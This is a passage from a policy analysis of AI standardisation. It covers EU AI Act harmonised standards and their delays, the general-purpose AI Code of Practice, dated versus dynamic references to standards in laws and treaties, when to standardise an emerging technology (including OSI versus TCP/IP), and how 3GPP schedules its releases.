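The objection to these measures is that they weaken consensus. If a small group settles the text, other experts have less chance to change it. If a country votes for a draft but points out a serious error, the standard could still be published with that error, and companies might rely on the flawed text for years while the committee writes the next version.

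CEN-CENELEC replies that the measures are exceptional and temporary, that the working groups still see every draft, and that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. It also says it consulted groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests.

The failed vote on quality management supports part of this reply. It shows that countries were still willing to reject a draft they considered unready, even after the boards had adopted the measures. However, a vote can only accept or reject a text, so it is a poor substitute for the discussions in which experts improve one. A rejection can also add more time than the shortcut saves.

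### The power the Commission has not used

The Commission could have written the missing rules itself. Article 41 of the Act allows it to adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It can do this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't fit the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard already cited or expected within a reasonable time.

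The standards bodies had missed two deadlines by the end of August 2025, but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use the power. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The Commission has good reasons for this caution. It would still need people who could write the tests, and the best qualified may already sit on JTC 21. Some of them might also stop working on the standards if the Commission announced its own version. But a fallback that the Commission is reluctant to use puts little pressure on a late committee. The neutral tie-breaker that Farrell and Simcoe describe has to step in at a set time, but the Commission didn't set one.

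### Who is in the room?

JTC 21's membership became the subject of a public dispute in 2025, when the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and it said consultants should have to name their clients. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September. Part of the concern was that the standards involve choices about fundamental rights as well as technical matters.

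The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21, according to a survey by the committee. The survey had 146 responses from 195 eligible people, and ETUC cautions that the responses may not be representative. The Commission has no official statistics, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The reply also leaves the complaint about consultants largely unanswered, since an expert counted as "independent" may have clients in the industry.

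The two sides also disagreed about the law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, and that the ruling therefore doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes. In an April 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not taken a position on documents from the drafting process.

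The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration, and announced the result two days later. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she wrote that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

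Greater openness could speed up the work or slow it down. If outsiders could see drafts earlier, the committee might discover serious objections before the enquiry, but it would also have more comments to answer.

### A code instead of a standard for frontier models

The ten areas in which the Commission requested standards concern high-risk systems. The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards to support those duties. It points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice instead.

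Independent experts wrote the Code, led by 13 chairs and vice-chairs, with comments from about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. They started at the end of September 2024 and published the final version on 10 July 2025. The Code took just over nine months, compared with 38 months for EN 18286, but missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks.

The Code was quicker partly because the chairs controlled the text. They took comments on successive drafts but didn't need to win a vote of national standards bodies, and nobody could delay publication by maintaining an objection. The Code also applies to far fewer companies than the high-risk rules.

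However, the Code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. Companies can rely on it to demonstrate compliance once the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but it gives no presumption of conformity. A company that followed a harmonised standard would have that presumption, so the authorities would have to prove that it did not comply. The 2026 regulation describes the effect of such codes as limited.

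The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule, on 2 August 2025, without any harmonised standards. The Commission could not fine providers for breaching these duties until a year later, so companies had time to adjust after the Code appeared. Providers of high-risk systems would have had no such period, because their duties and the penalties for breaching them were due to start on the same day.

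## What happens to a law or treaty when the standard it cites changes?

When a standards body publishes a new edition of a standard, a law that cites the standard does not necessarily change. A dated reference fixes one edition, which keeps its legal force until somebody amends the citation. A dynamic reference covers whichever edition is current, so revisions apply without a new legal act. The *undated reference* entry (2013) in Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary, notes that such a reference usually gives only the standard's number.

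ISO and IEC have long argued, as in their 1977 *ISO/IEC Guide 15*, that citing standards in law makes technical regulations easier to change as technology advances. But for strict duties, lawmakers mostly use dated references, which cite a specific edition and so give up much of that advantage. Dynamic references, which follow the latest edition, are more common where the duty leaves room to depart from the standard or where the standard is only guidance.

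### Ways to cite a standard

The model clauses in the table cite an imaginary standard for testing AI models, Standard 500.

| Form | Model clause | When a new edition applies |
|---|---|---|
| Dated | "Developers shall test each model in accordance with Standard 500:2027." | When lawmakers amend the clause |
| Dynamic | "Developers shall test each model in accordance with Standard 500, as revised from time to time." | On publication |
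| Dynamic with a transition | "Developers shall use the latest edition of Standard 500. They may use the previous edition for six months after a new one appears." | Six months after publication at the latest |
| Regulator's approval | "Developers shall use the latest edition of Standard 500 that the Authority has approved." | When the regulator approves it |
| Official list | "Authorities shall presume that a model meets Article 5 if it conforms to a standard on the Commission's list." | When the Commission changes the list |
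| General | "Parties shall use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules." | On publication, if the standard is relevant |

When a law relies on a regulator's approval or an official list, a public body still decides on each edition, but it can act without going back to parliament. Neither clause sets a deadline, so the delay depends on how quickly that body works. A general reference avoids naming a document that may go out of date, but leads to disputes about which standards are relevant.

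### Fixed editions in the United States and the EU

US federal agencies must use dated references when they make a standard part of a regulation. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits approval to one edition and excludes later amendments and revisions. The regulation must give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. To adopt a newer edition, the agency must publish a notice and amend the code, which normally means proposing the change, taking comments and issuing a final rule.

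Part 51, most of which dates from 1982, does not require agencies to check whether a cited edition is still current. An earlier version, the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (1979), required agencies to follow new procedures to keep their approvals, partly so that the cited material stayed up to date. Without that requirement, an agency with more urgent work can leave an old edition in place indefinitely.

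The EU also cites named editions of harmonised standards, so a revised edition of EN 18286, for example, would need its own citation. Because these citations are in the Official Journal and not in the legislation, the Commission can replace one without asking Parliament and the Council to amend the law.

### What treaties do

The Radio Regulations, ITU's treaty on radio frequencies, have unusually explicit rules for this. ITU's *Resolution 27 (Rev.WRC-19)* (2019) requires any citation that makes a Recommendation binding to identify the version. If ITU revises the Recommendation, the old version continues to apply until a world radiocommunication conference adopts the new one. These conferences, usually held every three or four years, receive a list of the incorporated Recommendations that have changed and decide whether to update the citations. A provision can refer to "the most recent version"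 only if it is not mandatory and uses a word such as "should" or "may".

The resolution recognises that incorporated texts should reflect recent technical developments, but also that governments need time to study the consequences of a change. Governments still take this need for time seriously. The Uganda Communications Commission's *National Preparatory Committee Towards WRC-27 Agenda Item Brief* (2026) lists challenges for the 2027 conference that include avoiding automatic regulatory changes and working out whether a revision makes any substantive technical change.

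MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, requires fuel suppliers to give each ship a bunker delivery note, a receipt that records properties such as density and sulphur content. Australia's maritime safety authority, AMSA, publishes a form for this receipt. The form's notes cite ISO 3675:1998 or ISO 12185:1996 for density, ISO 8754:2003 for sulphur and ISO 2719:2016 for flashpoint. All four references specify an edition by year, and the oldest and newest editions are 20 years apart.

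SOLAS, the treaty on the safety of ships, refers to IEC 60092, a series of standards on ships' electrical installations, without a date, but only in a footnote, as guidance. By contrast, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) writes the International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code, and amendments to the code bind states if they pass through SOLAS's own amendment procedure. Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. Tacit acceptance speeds up changes that the treaty's members have adopted themselves, whereas a dynamic reference brings in changes made by another body.

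UN vehicle rules use dated references too. UN Regulation No. 10, on electromagnetic interference in vehicles, lists the edition of each ISO and IEC standard it relies on. The version that took effect in October 2014 cited the 2004 edition of ISO 7637-2, on electrical disturbances in vehicle wiring, although ISO had already published a newer one in 2011.

World trade law comes closest to a dynamic reference. Article 2.4 of the WTO's agreement on technical barriers refers to "relevant international standards" without naming a document or a date. In a dispute over which fish could be sold as sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2002 that the article also applies to regulations older than the agreement. A regulation that matches the international standard when a government adopts it can therefore stop matching when the standards body revises the standard.

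The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, the SPS Agreement, is more specific because it names the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two UN agencies. It treats Codex food standards as the international benchmark, again without citing dated versions. National rules that conform to Codex standards are presumed to comply with the agreement.

Both WTO agreements let countries depart from a standard if they have adequate reasons, which is probably one reason governments could accept an open-ended reference. The Radio Regulations don't allow such departures from the texts they incorporate, and governments insist on seeing each edition of those texts before it applies.

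### How long old editions stay in force

In May 2022 ITU approved a new edition of Recommendation M.585, which covers the identity numbers ships use in radio communication. The Radio Regulations, a treaty, still cited the previous edition. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity found that M.585 was the only Recommendation incorporated in the treaty that had changed since the 2019 conference, and its members agreed to update the reference at the next conference, in 2023. The new edition of the *Radio Regulations* mostly took effect on 1 January 2025, so the old Recommendation kept its treaty status for about two years and seven months after ITU replaced it. The change had to wait for the conference and then for the revised treaty to take effect, and a dispute doesn't seem to have caused the delay.

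The US rules on dangerous goods had a shorter delay. Shippers could use Amendment 41-22 of the International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code from January 2023, and it became compulsory for international shipping in January 2024. PHMSA, the US agency that regulates the transport of hazardous materials, adopted it in April 2024 (PHMSA, 2024). US law had therefore kept the old edition for 15 months after shippers could start using the new one.

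PHMSA had covered the gap with a notice in November 2022, which promised not to enforce its out-of-date rule against companies that used the new international editions. The rule that PHMSA published in April 2024 also adopted the 2023–2024 aviation instructions of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which had less than nine months left to run.

### Who makes the law?

With a dynamic reference, a parliament or a group of states approves future versions of a standard before they are written. When the standards committee revises it, the law changes without a vote by any elected body. Medzmariashvili's *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards?* discusses whether the EU can lawfully delegate rule-making to standards bodies.

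Medzmariashvili was writing about *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) (C-613/14), a Court of Justice of the European Union case that began as a dispute over gravel. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and repairs cost €1.5 million. An Irish court found that the stone contained pyrite, a sulphur mineral, and did not meet the Irish version of the harmonised standard EN 13242:2002. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret a standard written by a private body.

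The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". The standard has legal effects even though companies can prove compliance by other means. The Court also ruled that it did not bind the Irish courts on how to prove a breach of contract, so they could accept tests other than the one the standard specified.

The Court answered the worry about delegation by describing the standard as an implementation measure within limits set by the directive. The Commission had requested the standard, monitored the work and published the citation that gave it legal effect. These controls apply to a particular text, so if every later edition gained legal effect automatically, the Commission would lose its final check and the EU would find the arrangement harder to defend on these grounds.

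In a treaty, a dynamic reference can also bind states to text they never saw. Joining the committee that writes the standard would partly solve this, but some countries lack the experts or the money. According to the World Bank, low-income countries participate in 7% of ISO's active technical committees, compared with 84% for high-income countries. If a low-income country ratified a treaty with a dynamic reference, a committee on which it had no vote could change its duties.

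Companies have a more practical objection. If a new edition applies from the day it is published, a developer can comply one day and break the law the next without changing anything. This is especially unfair if a breach carries fines or the new test takes months to set up.

### Safeguards

A transition period addresses the complaint about notice. ICAO's instructions on packaging marks, for instance, let companies apply the 2023–2024 provisions until the end of 2026. Packaging made before 2027 under the rules in force at the time can stay in use after that. A similar exemption for AI models already on sale would spare developers retesting them. It would matter more for models whose weights people have downloaded and can keep using for years than for models that companies soon replace.

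A review clause gives the parties a chance to reject a new edition of a standard before it binds them. The clause can require a decision before the edition applies, as in the Radio Regulations, or let the edition apply after a set period unless the parties object. Requiring a decision gives governments more control but brings back much of the delay. A right to object is faster, but a small ministry might miss the deadline and accept a change it hasn't examined.

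Lawmakers can also limit what the committee can change. Under ITU's resolution, the treaty can incorporate part of a document instead of all of it, and conferences are to put short texts directly into the treaty. An AI treaty could use a dynamic reference for a test procedure but keep the pass mark in its own text, which would leave the most political choice to governments. The committee could still in effect lower the pass mark by making the test easier.

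### Can the public read the standard?

Standards bodies usually sell their documents, which becomes a problem when the documents have legal force. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, a US non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling (C-588/21 P), relying on the James Elliott case to find an overriding public interest in access. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?* calls the decision a landmark. National standards bodies have since set up online platforms for access, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*.

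In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on access to international standards cited in EU law (C-155/24). A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted to check whether filter cigarettes met the EU's limits on tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. The directive requires laboratories to measure these by ISO methods, which the Official Journal had not published. The Court held in *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) that people must have free access to such standards and that the EU must bear the cost. But the foundation had seen the standards, so it could not insist on a different method.

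CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment because it leaves copyright in place. ISO and IEC had already taken the Commission to court over access to their own documents. They argued, among other things, that the Commission failed to consult them and never assessed whether the public interest in disclosure extends to international standards (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025).

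A treaty with a dynamic reference would need to arrange access to every future edition, and someone would have to pay for it. ITU avoids the problem by publishing the incorporated Recommendations as a volume of the Radio Regulations. The money matters more to ISO, because sales and membership fees support its central secretariat. Free access might reduce that income, though it would affect drafting less, since employers pay for the experts' time.

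### Standards inside standards

A law that cites one standard may bring in several others, because standards cite each other. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2*, the drafting rules for both organisations, apply the same distinction between dated and undated references to these citations. If a standard cites another with a date, only that edition applies; otherwise, the latest edition applies, including any amendments.

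A current standard can therefore still require an old edition of another standard. The gravel standard in James Elliott required laboratories to measure sulphur by EN 1744-1:1998, a test method that CEN had adopted without a request from the Commission. If CEN had published a better test in 2003, a supplier would still have needed the 1998 one to benefit from the presumption of conformity until CEN revised the gravel standard and the Commission cited the revision.

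SC 42's standards cite each other in the same way. Its management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001:2023, cites the 2022 edition of the terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, so the amendment that adds generative AI to the terminology standard will not apply to the management-system standard until SC 42 updates that reference.

When a regulator approves a fixed edition of a standard, part of its content may still change if the standard cites another document without a date and another committee revises that document. To keep a duty fixed, the regulator would have to check the references inside the standard as well as the date of the standard itself.

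Delays also add up when a rule passes through several bodies. The UN's model rules on dangerous goods reached their 22nd edition in 2021. The IMO based Amendment 41-22 of its own dangerous goods code on that edition, and shippers could use the amendment from January 2023. The US adopted both in April 2024. IHMM's *Global DG Compliance Matrix 2026 Update* (2026) recommends that companies use the 24th edition of the UN rules, published in 2025, only for planning until a transport code or a country adopts it.

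Updating a dated reference can occasionally be simple. The 2024 edition of the IMDG Code cited the ninth revision of the UN system for classifying and labelling chemicals. The Compliance Center's *IMDG Code Amendment 42-24* reports that IMO changed this to the eleventh revision in December 2025. IMO made the change in a list of corrections, *IMDG Code 2024 Edition (Amendment 42-24)* (2025), which also changes "unit" to "units" in a rule about explosives. This method is quick, but a reader could easily mistake such an update for the correction of a typing error.

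### How much time a dynamic reference saves

Suppose a standards body publishes a new edition in January 2028. One law has a dated reference, and amending it takes 18 months, so the new edition applies from July 2029. Another law has a dynamic reference with a six-month transition, so the new edition applies from July 2028, 12 months earlier.

How much this matters depends on how often the standard changes. If a new edition appears every C months and the law takes U months to adopt it, the law relies on a superseded edition for U/C of the time, as long as U is less than C. With a new edition every 24 months, the dated reference is out of date 75% of the time and the dynamic one 25%. The IMDG Code changes every two years, so the 15-month delay in the US rules on dangerous goods leaves them out of date 63% of the time. If the standard changed every year, the law with the dated reference would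 never cite the current edition. By the time it adopted the 2028 edition, the 2029 edition would have been out for six months.

A ministry could narrow the gap by preparing its amendment while countries vote on the final draft of an ISO or IEC standard, since the draft's technical content is already fixed. This would save weeks or a few months, but not the full year.

Both laws in the example must still wait until January 2028 for the committee to finish. A dynamic reference does not shorten that wait and might lengthen it. If a text will become law automatically, companies have more to gain from controlling it, and in Farrell and Simcoe's bargaining models, higher stakes mean longer delays. A dated reference may also raise the stakes if everyone expects lawmakers to adopt the next edition, so the difference in delay between the two kinds of reference could be small.

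The cigarette case shows that a dynamic reference can do little when the standard itself is flawed. The directive cites the ISO methods by number, without dates, so a revised method could apply without a new directive. A Rotterdam court had found the existing method inconsistent with the directive because it takes too little account of smokers covering part of the filter. The foundation must still use it until ISO revises the standards or the Commission uses its own power to change the method.

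The SPS Agreement recognises a Codex limit on pesticide residues as soon as Codex adopts it. But the World Bank found that countries had set limits for 1,144 pesticides in rice, while Codex had approved limits for only 66.

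## Should a standard come before or after the technology settles?

A committee that needs three and a half years can still publish on time if it starts early enough. But its experts then have to describe a technology that hardly anyone has used, and they may get it wrong. With AI, that risk is fairly small for terminology and management processes and much larger for test methods and pass marks.

### Early, alongside or late

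One common scheme sorts standards by when they appear in a technology's life. It comes from *A framework for standardization in telecommunications and information technology* (Sherif, 2001). *Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation* (Ho and O'Sullivan, 2015) reviews it alongside other work on timing.

An anticipatory standard comes out while the technology is new and not yet widely used. Bluetooth began as one. A responsive standard comes late in the technology's development and records what companies already sell or do. A participatory standard, such as V.90 for 56K modems, falls between the two. It is developed alongside products and revised as its writers learn from them. Many standards are mixtures. GSM, the European mobile phone standard, included a platform for future services from the start but also drew on feedback from the market.

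Before computing, standards bodies mostly worked responsively, reducing the number of variants already on sale. According to Byrne and Golder's *The diffusion of anticipatory standards*, standards bodies moved towards anticipatory standards in the late 1980s because they were already worried about keeping up with the rapid growth of computing. They hoped that a standard published ahead of the technology would guide the market.

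An early standard can stop companies from committing to incompatible designs, and it lets investors know what to build for. But if nobody yet knows what users need, its drafters may fill it with irrelevant detail. Ho and O'Sullivan therefore recommend a narrow scope and a minimum set of features. A late standard rests on more evidence, but by then companies have investments to protect, which makes consensus harder. Television ended up with several incompatible transmission standards for this reason.

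### How an industry gets stuck

In a 1985 model, Farrell and Saloner showed how companies can stay with an inferior standard even when all of them would gain from leaving it together. In a simplified version, two companies use an old standard, and a new one would be worth 4 more to each if both moved. A company that moved alone would lose 6. If a company thinks its rival will follow with probability p, moving is worthwhile only if 4p − 6(1 − p) is positive, which means p must exceed 0.6. If each company puts the chance at 50%, both stay with the old standard.

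This inertia depends on uncertainty, since both companies would move if each knew that the other wanted to. A committee can help by letting them say so, but Farrell and Saloner found that talking can make the inertia worse when the companies disagree about which standard is better.

Around the same time, the economist Paul David argued that a government can easily influence the choice of standard only during a "narrow window", before users have committed to one. But that is also when it knows least about the options, so he called governments "blind giants". He called the users left with the losing technology "angry orphans".

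Cabral and Kretschmer model a similar dilemma in *Standards battles and public policy*. Users arrive one at a time and choose between two standards. Each user gains 1 from choosing the standard they prefer, plus w for every existing user of the standard they choose. Once one standard leads by more than 1/w users (ten if w is 0.1), every new user chooses it, even those who prefer the rival. The government knows that most users prefer one of the standards but doesn't know which one.

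A government that cares only about today's users should immediately back a standard with a clear lead, because that standard already has the larger network. A government that cares only about future users should wait until just before lock-in, when it has the most information, and then help the trailing standard. If it had to act when the leader was eight users ahead, for example, it should steer the next four users to the rival, halving the lead. This keeps the contest open without discarding the evidence that the leader may be better. For governments between these extremes, the best policy may be to do nothing.

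Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with an inferior technology. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, but Farrell and Simcoe note that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the evidence. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that markets typically move to the best technology if the benefits exceed the cost of switching. Few natural experiments could settle the question, because the early lead would have to be random and one technology would have to be clearly better.

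### Choosing now or waiting

Suppose a committee choosing between two designs has a 50% chance of picking the worse one if it decides now. A wrong standard costs users €4 million in the first period. In the second, they can switch for €10 million or keep it and lose €12 million. If the committee waits, harm or incompatibility costs users €6 million in the first period, after which everyone knows which design is better.

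Choosing now costs 0.5 × (4 + 10) = €7 million on average. Waiting costs €6 million, so the committee should wait. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with costs in millions of euros.

| Assumption | Choose now | Wait | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 7 | 6 | wait |
| Switching costs 6, not 10 | 5 | 6 | choose now |
| Switching costs 20 | 8 | 6 | wait |
| The first period without a standard costs 9, not 6 | 7 | 9 | choose now |
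| An immediate choice has a 30% chance of being wrong | 4.2 | 6 | choose now |
| After waiting, the choice still has a 25% chance of being wrong | 7 | 9 | choose now |

If switching to a better standard costs users €20 million and keeping the wrong one costs them only €12 million, they keep the wrong one. They are locked in, even though everyone knows a better design exists.

The committee also has to learn a lot by waiting. With the original costs, waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a wrong choice from 50% to about 8% or less. Otherwise, the committee does better to publish now and correct mistakes later.

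A committee can also standardise some features and leave the details open. Van Wegberg discusses such "meta-standards" in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions* (2003). If a meta-standard prevented half of the first-period harm without committing anyone to either design, the total cost would be €3 million, less than choosing now or waiting. The saving would shrink if companies filled in the details in incompatible ways, which van Wegberg identifies as the main disadvantage.

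### OSI and TCP/IP

The best-known example of standards that were written before the technology settled and then failed is Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which was meant to connect computers of different makes. TCP/IP, the protocols the Internet runs on, became dominant instead. The historian Andrew Russell tells the story in *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013).

British computer companies proposed an ISO committee on computer networking in 1977. The committee held its first full meeting early the next year, and its Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) reference model, which divides networking into seven layers, became an International Standard in 1984. The computer engineers wanted each packet of data to travel independently, while the telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. They settled the dispute by including both options, which made OSI larger and more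 complex. According to one American delegate, IBM used the quarrels to steer the work towards its own interests.

Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the basis of TCP/IP in 1974. The next year, an international telecommunications committee rejected a related proposal from Cerf's working group as too risky and untested. Cerf left the group and joined Kahn at ARPA, the US defence research agency, where they developed the protocols with a small community of contractors. On 1 January 1983, ARPA forced everyone on its network to use TCP/IP. The rival OSI model did not come out until the following year.

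Governments still expected OSI to win. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers after August 1990. But in 1989 Brian Carpenter, who supported OSI, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. By about 1994 TCP/IP was clearly dominant, according to Maathuis and Smit's *The Battle Between Standards*.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google.org, attributes much of TCP/IP's success to "rough consensus and running code". Under this practice, Internet engineers agreed broadly, tested working software and revised. The report contrasts this with OSI's formal process and recommends that AI governance be as adaptive as the Internet engineers' approach.

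The lesson is plausible, but the result has several other explanations. ARPA paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. By 1987 two more networks funded by the US government used it (Internet Hall of Fame, *Untold Internet*, 2015). Faveri and colleagues themselves write that American government adoption and procurement helped TCP/IP win regardless of its merits. But procurement can't fully explain the result, since the Department of Commerce ordered agencies to buy OSI.

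Price also mattered, because companies could implement TCP/IP for free but had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO. Commercial demand was growing too, and *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) stresses start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold equipment to large organisations that wanted to connect their computers.

Other engineers put more weight on TCP/IP's head start. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a reply to Russell's article, calls its installed base "a really Big Deal", because a larger network is more useful to join. In a 2026 mailing-list discussion, *Quantifying OSI*, Craig Partridge suggests comparing the hours each side spent running a network. He argues that writing the software was the easier part, since by then a graduate student could implement an OSI protocol in a semester.

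A single explanation may not even cover all of OSI. Jakobs found in *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?* that two popular explanations for the Internet's victory do not explain why OSI's e-mail standard failed.

Iteration probably helped TCP/IP by producing a working network early, which then attracted users. But the government paid for much of that work, and a large installed base would have been an advantage under any process. One contest can't separate these causes. It also doesn't show that standards should wait for the market, because TCP/IP's designers published it long before most businesses had heard of the Internet, though they tested it as they went.

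The Internet engineers' later record also weakens the claim that iterative processes stay fast. By 2020 their documents took more than three years, almost as long as SC 42's standards. And they found it hard to replace their own Internet Protocol. They defined a new version, IPv6, in 1996, but in 2013 it carried only about 1% of traffic.

Internet engineers had also quarrelled about choosing a standard too soon. In 1992 their leaders favoured an OSI protocol to replace the Internet Protocol, and the engineers revolted. Russell blames prejudice against OSI. Crocker, who was on the steering group at the time, replies in *OSI* (2013) that the protocol had a reasonable chance until the leaders chose it before the community had finished comparing the options.

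### Which AI standards can come early?

OSI's protocols lost to TCP/IP, but engineers still use its seven layers to describe networks. The layers are closer to a vocabulary than to a design, which fits the view that AI terminology is a good subject for early standards. Management-system standards are also fairly safe to write early because, like terminology, they go out of date slowly.

It is harder to decide when to standardize test methods. Ho and O'Sullivan cite work by Blind and Gauch that places measurement standards early, during research, because scientists need common methods to compare results. Standards for acceptable quality come later, as products move from pilots to mass markets. By this reasoning, a committee should start on AI test methods now and leave the pass marks for later. However, it is difficult to agree on a method before researchers know how to measure the property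 in question.

The European Commission recommended a definition of nanomaterials before laboratories had a consistent way to apply it. Under the 2011 definition, a material qualified if at least half its particles measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension, but laboratories using different techniques classified identical materials differently. From 2013 to 2018, an EU project called NanoDefine examined more than 40 techniques, compared results between laboratories and wrote procedures, as Faveri and colleagues describe. It also built a software tool to which new methods could be added, and the tool still worked when the Commission revised the definition in 2022.

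Pre-standardisation research, such as the NanoDefine project, shows whether a method is ready to become a standard. For AI, a comparable project might give ten laboratories the same model and the same test and see whether they get the same score. If they don't, whether a model passes would depend partly on which laboratory tested it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in 2024, has priorities that include common testing practices and shared ways of interpreting results. However, NanoDefine took five years, and its subject changed far more slowly than frontier models do.

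Details fixed early in a standard can also be expensive to undo. The EU's INSPIRE Directive of 2007 required countries to share environmental data in common formats, and its technical specifications were designed for data that rarely changed. The Netherlands later had to build costly software to connect them to live air-quality monitoring. Still, more than 95% of the datasets were accessible by 2023, so the early standard achieved much of its purpose despite its outdated parts.

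Compatibility standards for AI are already developing alongside products. Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a common way to connect AI systems to outside tools and data. With a common standard, connecting ten AI systems to 20 tools takes about 30 pieces of software, one for each system and each tool, instead of the 200 it could take otherwise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted the protocol. Developers gain directly from this kind of standard, so its success is weak evidence of how quickly they would agree on a safety test.

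A safety test probably creates less lock-in than a network protocol, because a developer can run two tests on the same model. But replacing a test can be hard if a law cites it, auditors have trained on it, or regulators want results they can compare with earlier years. A committee can make replacement easier by giving the first version of its standard an expiry date, as IEEE does with trial-use standards.

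### Can a committee wait for AI to settle?

Waiting to set a standard can help identify a technology worth adopting. For second-generation mobile phones, the European Commission mandated one standard early, while the US regulator left the choice to the market. Europeans adopted the phones faster and could use them more easily when travelling, advantages that lasted for years but later faded. Competition in the US helped to identify CDMA, which both sides then used in their competing third-generation standards.

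The 1865 telegraph convention came after countries had already built incompatible networks, although Faveri and colleagues present it as a success for early standards. The delegates could see which differences caused trouble at the borders and fix those.

Waiting worked in these cases because the harm was mostly inconvenience and the contest produced lasting information. Neither condition clearly holds for frontier AI. If a missing safety test lets a model cause a serious accident, a better test two years later can't undo the accident. What a committee learns may also go out of date. Experience with testing chatbots in 2024 was useful, but it didn't settle how to test agents that work for days. Responsive standards come when a technology's progress is levelling off, and frontier models are still improving quickly.

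A standard can be ready when a technology of this kind arrives only if work on it starts beforehand. Google began hosting agents in May 2026. At SC 42's median speed, a test standard published that month would have needed approval between September 2022 and January 2023, around the time ChatGPT came out. No committee could have written a good test for such agents at that time.

A standards body could have written part of a standard before the technology settled. A short standard might have required every test report to state which version of the model the testers used, what software and tools it ran with, and how much computing power it was allowed. Those requirements would have stayed useful for reasoning models in 2024 and agents in 2026, even though the tests had to change.

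## How does 3GPP publish mobile-network standards on a schedule?

3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for 3G to 6G mobile networks, sets a date for each edition in advance and usually leaves out whatever isn't ready. Since 2019 it has finished a new edition every 19 or 20 months on average. A single feature can still take five years. The companies involved also have commercial reasons to finish, which mostly don't exist for AI safety tests.

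### Seven bodies and their member companies

3GPP's working procedures (2025) describe it as a collaboration between seven standards bodies: ARIB and TTC in Japan, ATIS in the United States, CCSA in China, ETSI in Europe, TSDSI in India and TTA in South Korea. A company that joins one of these bodies can send delegates to 3GPP meetings, where they represent the company rather than a country. 3GPP's specifications have no legal standing until the seven bodies turn them into their own standards (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21*, 2026).

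3GPP divides its work among three groups: one covers radio, another the overall system and its security, and the third the core network (the central part that connects calls and data) and terminals such as phones. Their working groups draft the text, and all three hold plenary (full) meetings in the same week every March, June, September and December, twice as often as SC 42 meets. More than 590 delegates attended the June 2026 plenaries in Singapore.

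3GPP groups try to reach consensus first. If they can't, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Opponents with 30% of the votes can block a proposal, which is close to the ISO and IEC rule that more than a quarter can block an enquiry draft. When a group must choose between two designs, the chair puts each to a separate yes-or-no vote and decides the order of the votes.

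### From a service to a frozen protocol

3GPP publishes its standards in editions called releases, each a set of specifications from which companies can build a complete mobile system. 3GPP's *Releases* defines three stages that features in a release go through. Stage 1 describes the service from the user's point of view, stage 2 divides the job among parts of the network, and stage 3 sets out the exact protocols.

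For satellite text messaging, for instance, stage 1 might require that a phone can send a message where there is no mast. Stage 2 would specify which part of the network tracks the satellite, and stage 3 would define the signals. 3GPP often studies feasibility before stage 1 and may write test specifications after stage 3.

3GPP freezes the three stages one after another. After a freeze, companies can still submit change requests, which are proposals to alter particular passages. These requests can correct serious errors or make documents in the same release consistent, but they can't normally add or change functions. A plenary can allow other changes if there is consensus that they are justified.

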